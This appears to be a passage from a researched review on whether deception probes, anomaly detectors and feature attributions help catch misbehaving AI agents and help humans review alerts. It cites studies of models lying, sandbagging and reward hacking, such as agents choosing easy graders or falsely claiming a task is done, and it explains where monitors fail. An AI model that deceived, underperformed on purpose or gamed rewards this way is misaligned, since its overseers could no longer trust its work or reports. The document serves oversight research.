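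Extra normal runs can't rule out every coincidence among a few anomalous ones. Suppose 5,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features are each present in 10% of runs, independently of each other. On average, five of them will be present in all three of the company's anomalous runs. More normal runs would only confirm that these features are rare in normal behaviour, which makes them look like good evidence of an anomaly. With ten anomalous runs, such a coincidence would almost never happen.

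In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam test, doubling the positives with examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but using generated examples to increase them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. The researchers suspect the probes had begun to learn the style of the generated text, which would be another shortcut.

### New kinds of deception

The cues with the largest coefficients may transfer worst. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports that a logistic regression trained on role-played deception had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of lies about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly at a task. Probes trained directly on these three kinds of deception reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information.

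The researchers took the first 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each new kind of deception, they then searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would work best. Sets of 8 to 15 components raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples of the new deception, so these results don't show what a company could achieve without them.

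Selecting the components with the largest standardised coefficients in the role-play probe did no better than using all the activations. Selecting components by what they responded to worked better. A language model described each component from its eight highest- and eight lowest-scoring training texts, then rated how likely the component was to apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.662 on sandbagging, without using any of the new data.

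So the descriptions contained useful information about which components would transfer. They may still be wrong about what the components represent, because Yoo and Skapars didn't change any component while the model was running to see the effect. The researchers also tested only one model and one source of training data.

Other new kinds of deception can reverse a probe's scores. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on straightforward lies and tested them on four other kinds. The table gives the AUCs for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie, using activations after a follow-up question.

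| Kind of lie | One fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, made on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

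An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Reversing its output would give 0.87, but a company would have to know in advance to do that in this case. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned something that accompanies lies in the training data but honest answers here. We can't tell from the AUC alone which explanation is right. Dictionary features didn't solve the problem. On another model, Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.31 on the last kind of lie with dictionary features and 0.35 with raw activations.

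### An internal warning in context

A probe's warning may also mean different things in different situations, because an agent inclined to cheat can do so only when it has a way to. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied this with a text game in which agents do household tasks. They added actions that let an agent collect reward without doing the task, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. The agents were versions of the same language models, fine-tuned on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples.

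At each step, a classifier using dictionary features scored the agent's reasoning for reward hacking. A logistic regression then predicted whether the next action would be bad in general, or specifically an exploit. Its inputs were the reward-hacking score, the model's uncertainty about its next words (entropy), and context such as the step number, the previous action and the amount of reasoning allowed.

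The table gives the results for the Qwen models. The gain is the improvement in average precision over guessing. Average precision measures how many alerts are correct across all thresholds.

| Signals | Gain for bad actions | Gain for exploits | Exploits caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking score alone | 0.020 | 0.109 | 68% |
| All internal signals and context | 0.164 | 0.111 | 60% |

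Context and uncertainty clearly helped to predict bad actions, although uncertainty alone gave a gain of 0.102. They hardly helped to predict exploits, which are closer to what the reward-hacking score is meant to detect. Adding only uncertainty to the score raised the gain to 0.131 but reduced the share of exploits caught to 61%. These differences are small, given that only 184 of the 7,322 steps were exploits.

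The reward-hacking score was also a poor guide to which models cheated most. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but exploits made up about 1% of its actions. The version trained on an equal mixture averaged 0.89, and its rate was about 22%. (The paper reports 1.9% and 45%, but its total of 184 exploits fits only if these rates count each exploit twice.)

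Wilhelm and Kao trained the classifier to distinguish the version with only ordinary examples from the one with only reward-hacking examples. A high score may therefore partly reflect which version is running, much as the invented detector's score reflects the test environment. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that a high score indicates an internal state that becomes dangerous only in some situations.

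Combining all the versions in one test also makes the results harder to interpret. About three quarters of the exploits came from the equal-mixture version, so flagging every step from that version would catch more exploits than any monitor in the table while flagging only 8% of all steps. The score was also informative within that version, with an AUC of 0.83 at one reasoning length, but this was the best of several results and involved only 39 exploits. An intervention provides better evidence that the score reflects something relevant. Subtracting a reward-hacking direction from the activations while the agent ran reduced cheating in some of the mixed versions, though not in every setting.

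### Attributions as inputs to a detector

Attributions can also serve as a detector's inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses only examples of normal behaviour to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal. Attributions seem well suited to this because they describe which parts of the model affected the answer.

The research group EleutherAI tested this idea on Mistral 7B, a language model fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions as accurately as possible when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first set of names, then had to recognise when the model was following the unreliable rule on harder questions with new names. Some detectors used the model's activations. Others used estimates of how much the answer would change if the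 output of each attention head, which moves information between tokens, were replaced by its average or otherwise altered.

When detectors had to score each answer as it came, the best activation-based detector had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the best one based on estimated effects. The activation-based detector measured the distance from normal activations, adjusted for correlations, as in the earlier two-sensor example. When detectors could first use the whole unlabelled test set, activations led by more, with 0.94 against 0.84. Combining activations with estimated effects didn't significantly improve accuracy. Attribution-based detectors did notably better on one dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, and some were less sensitive to the choice of layer. These results come from one model with one kind of artificial misbehaviour. EleutherAI thinks better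 ways of scoring the attributions might help.

All the methods had trouble with a set of science questions. More than 95% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions used in training and "false" for the hard test questions. A detector could therefore treat "true" as part of normal behaviour and flag accurate answers just because they were "false".

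## Whether attributions help people review alerts

Someone reviewing the invented alert can already see what the agent did and the detector's 88% probability that it is an anomaly. The attribution adds that files touched contributed 7 points, task size −1 and the new credential 2. This information is useful only if it helps the reviewer make better decisions, or equally good ones in less time. A fair test therefore compares reviewers who have the data, the score and the attribution with reviewers who have only the data and the score.

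One reason to expect little help from attributions in reviewing alerts is that they are derived from the features and the detector, so they contain no new facts about the action. If two actions have identical features and only one is legitimate, their attributions are still identical. An attribution can still direct the reviewer to the right part of a long record. It can also let the reviewer discount a feature that raised the score, such as a new credential that the reviewer knows the IT department issued that morning.

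### Easier things to measure

Many studies measure whether people like an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians strongly supported SHAP, and one said that its top feature was what they would have guessed at first glance. An explanation that confirms a first guess may not change any decision. Opinions also depend on the format. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) disliked an explanation that highlighted words in suspected fake reviews.

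In other studies, people grade the explanations. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), language models turned SHAP values into short narratives about money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. Evaluators graded the narratives for accuracy, plausibility and completeness, among other things. All 20 alerts were confirmed cases, so the test couldn't show whether a narrative helps an analyst dismiss a false alert. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) collected ratings of how faithful, complete and well written its explanations were.

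A third substitute is to ask people to predict the model's output from an explanation. Few reviewers need to do this, since the output is already on their screen. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which success at this task didn't predict whether explanations helped people with the real task.

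Even studies of real decisions can fail to test attributions separately from predictions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients' disease would be controlled, first alone and then with a logistic regression's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. Because the second round added both the prediction and the SHAP values, the SHAP values may have contributed nothing.

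Better predictions don't always lead to different decisions, either. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that a model's predictions made clinicians' prognoses more accurate but didn't change their key decisions about palliative care and advance care planning.

### Students with and without SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) makes the right comparison, between people's judgments with and without SHAP values, but its participants were students instead of professional reviewers. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest was correct to classify each person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five features and the model's confidence. For ten cases, they answered first without SHAP values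 and then again with them.

Accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them, not a significant difference. Weerts and colleagues also used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference large enough to matter, and they were able to rule out one of more than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, although they treated 978 pairs of answers as independent when these came from 102 students and ten cases. The students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given. In a separate set of tasks, self-reported mental effort was practically the same with and without SHAP values.

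The second experiment avoided repeated answers. Each of 57 participants, mostly graduate students, saw some cases with SHAP values and others without, while a second group saw the reverse. Both groups judged predictions of whether pupils would pass mathematics, based on 13 features. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference, but this result is much less precise. The estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96. SHAP values could therefore have halved the odds of a correct answer or multiplied them by 2.6.

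The SHAP values directed participants' attention as intended, but there is no sign that this improved their answers. In one case where the number of absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the value mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. Similar shifts appeared in five of the 14 cases. Participants could read all 5 or 13 features anyway, so the experiments are weak evidence about records with hundreds of features.

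### The same fraud analysts, twice

Two studies tested attributions on the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's random forest automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts only see those in between.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) ran the first study in three stages. The analysts first reviewed 200 purchases with only the data, then another 200 with the data and the model's score. In the third stage they also saw the six features with the largest attributions, shown in red if they raised the fraud score and in green if they lowered it. They reviewed 300 purchases with each of LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for decision trees. Half of the purchases in the study were fraudulent.

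The analysts' accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the model's score, and between 57% and 60% with attributions. The gain from attributions over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. The analysts were fastest with TreeInterpreter, at 43 seconds per purchase, compared with 45 seconds for the score alone and 60 for the data alone.

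Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and used 500 purchases per condition. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In two new placebo conditions, the explanations listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

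The main measure was now money:

share of revenue lost = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking a legitimate one costs only $80, because many customers will pay another way or come back later. Approving a legitimate one earns $400, counting the customer's future purchases.

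| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time per purchase, 2022 | Same, without escalation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
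| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Data, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

None of the attribution methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy compared with the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real attributions. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

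The published times include ten minutes for every escalated purchase, which the last column subtracts. Most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations (2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%), while attributions also made the analysts' own work take longer. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts learned to ignore explanations over time, because they spent less time on random explanations, which came near the end, than on SHAP explanations, which came first. Subtracting the escalation time removes that difference.

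### Why the conclusion changed

Accuracy depends on how common fraud is. In the first study, the analysts caught 36% of the fraud and blocked 16% of legitimate purchases with the data alone, while with SHAP they caught 31% and blocked 12%. If they had behaved the same way with a fraud rate of 15%, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone and 79% with SHAP, so the ranking would have reversed.

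Accuracy isn't a good measure even at the real fraud rate. An analyst who approved everything in the second study would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition in the table. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, this analyst would also have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than the analysts in any condition. Of the conditions, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss. Measuring lost revenue depends on estimated costs, but it at least counts a missed fraud as worse than a blocked customer.

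The fraud rate doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. If the first study's results were reweighted to a 15% fraud rate, showing the score without attributions would still rank last, with about 72% accuracy, whereas in the second study it improved accuracy over showing only the data. The analysts may have approached a realistic mixture of purchases differently, or learned from their earlier experience. Because the researchers changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample sizes together, we can't tell how much each mattered.

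Neither study found that attributions significantly improved accuracy over the score, so the studies disagree less on this question than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. But neither result rules out a useful effect. Reviewers caught 49% of the fraud with the score and 38% with SHAP. Only about 75 of the 500 purchases in each condition were fraudulent, so each percentage has a standard error of almost six points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

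The study had only three analysts, so its results show little about how much reviewers vary, and having them review more purchases would not fix this. The results are still informative about that team, since the three were all the analysts the organisation had for this work. All three went through the stages in the same order, which mixes the effect of each explanation with practice and fatigue. They also reviewed only purchases about which the model was uncertain, where its attributions may be least useful.

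In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked them carefully. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, and suggested that the interface bring the important data together on one screen. This layout would use attributions to arrange the record instead of adding another panel to read.

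### Showing one feature at a time

*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) proposed showing the reviewer one feature at a time until the reviewer has enough information to decide. A good feature order lets the reviewer recognise an anomaly after seeing only a few.

The method works with detectors that estimate how probable each combination of feature values is. Its recommended version chooses

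next feature = the one that makes the features shown so far, together with it, least probable

Suppose the invented action took place on a Sunday, as 3% of normal actions do. About 1% of normal actions use a new credential. If task size and excess follow bell curves, about 1.1% touch exactly 24 files and 5.5% belong to a task of exactly 12 files. Ranking each feature separately by rarity would put task size last, after Sunday. The sequential method also starts with the credential and the 24 files, but it shows task size next, because only about 0.6% of normal actions that touch 24 files belong to 12-file tasks. This order shows the reviewer sooner why touching 24 files is suspicious.

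Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on a simulated analyst. They trained a separate random forest for each set of features the analyst might see, to estimate the probability that a case was normal. The simulated analyst recognised an anomaly when this probability fell to a threshold of 10%, 20% or 30%, and they averaged over the three thresholds. They used more than 10,000 test sets derived from seven public datasets with 3 to 11 features.

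The simulated analyst needed fewer features with every method than with a random order. Choosing features that look improbable together worked at least as well as choosing features whose removal makes the case look normal, and clearly better on four of the seven datasets. But the sequential method hardly improved on ranking features separately, except when the researchers replaced the detector's probabilities with the simulated analyst's own. On a network intrusion dataset with 41 features, the analyst needed only about one feature on average, so those anomalies were probably easy to recognise once the right feature was visible.

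The journal version of *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* explicitly assumes that an analyst with all the features and enough time can always recognise an anomaly, and that each additional feature takes more effort to review. Unlike a random forest, a person may also have made up their mind before reaching the tenth feature, and so give it less weight than the first.

The evaluation counts only real anomalies, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the order of features may not help analysts clear normal cases. It could even make this harder, because the most suspicious features also come first in a false alert, and a reviewer who stops early may never reach the feature that would have shown the case to be normal. Since false alerts often outnumber real ones, a test with people would need to include both.

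### More confidence without more accuracy

Stopping early is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Explanations can make this worse. Weerts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing people a model's internals made them less able to notice its mistakes on unusual cases, which are the cases an anomaly detector sends to reviewers.

Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts said they were sure of their decision for 24% of purchases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The greatest loss also occurred with LIME. The analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations as much poorer information than the genuine ones, but their decisions were no better with the genuine ones.

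People checking AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent that searched the web had answered questions correctly. Participants always saw the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots. Half the time, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant steps.

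Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the list. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the list and 271 seconds without it, though with so few participants this difference could be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

One likely reason is that the researchers based the green check marks on the agent's own reasoning, including its mistakes, so a mark meant only that the agent believed it had met a requirement. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable. A plausible attribution could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

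*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports more encouraging results for other kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated security alerts with an AI system's recommendation. Their accuracy was 65% when they saw only the system's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% when they saw the confidence and could open a written reason. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much.

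This suggests that explanations can help people review alerts, and that asking what would change the result may be more useful than reading a list of reasons. But each participant classified only four alerts per format, and Rajhans, who works for a security company, doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they usually were, explanations could raise accuracy just by making people more likely to agree with the AI.

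Suppose an explanation makes reviewers 10 percentage points more likely to confirm any alert, real or false. In a test where half the alerts are real, their accuracy stays the same. If only 18% are real, as in the earlier calculation for rare anomalies, accuracy falls by 6.4 points, because reviewers gain 1.8 points by confirming more real alerts but lose 8.2 by confirming more false ones.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) comes closer to testing attributions in security work, because participants classified network alerts with SHAP values on screen. But the study compared different amounts of help from another tool, so it can't isolate the effect of the SHAP values. A search in October 2026 found no controlled study that gave reviewers attributions for alerts about an AI agent's actions.

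### The case for developers

Defenders of attribution can reply that these studies tested the wrong people. Jesus and colleagues themselves point out that different users have different goals and need different explanations. A reviewer must judge one action, often within a minute, and usually can't change the detector. A developer wants to know whether the detector is sound, can compare attributions across thousands of alerts, and can test a suspicion by editing inputs or retraining. A misleading attribution may also do more harm during review, because the reviewer may miss an attack, while a developer may only lose an afternoon.

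The 7 points for the invented staging folder, for instance, would be little use to a reviewer but a clear warning to a developer.

There are real examples too, such as the bias audit that followed the account-takeover study and the formatting shortcut that Anthropic found in its classifier. But they don't show how often attributions or coefficients lead developers to look for faults that don't exist, or whether the developers would have found the real faults anyway by comparing error rates.

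The paper that introduced LIME includes a small experiment closer to a developer's task. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is direct evidence that attributions can expose a shortcut. But the same students answered both times, and no control group judged the predictions twice without seeing explanations. Snow in a picture is also easier to recognise than a shortcut spread over 20 features with ordinary names would be.

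*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test whether attributions help developers find faults in detectors. The researchers built a driving agent that changes its behaviour after a particular event, then asked 13 graduate students to find the event using one of two explanation tools, neither of which used attributions. A company could plant known faults in several detectors, give attributions to only some developers, and count how many faults each group finds and how many sound features it wrongly blames.
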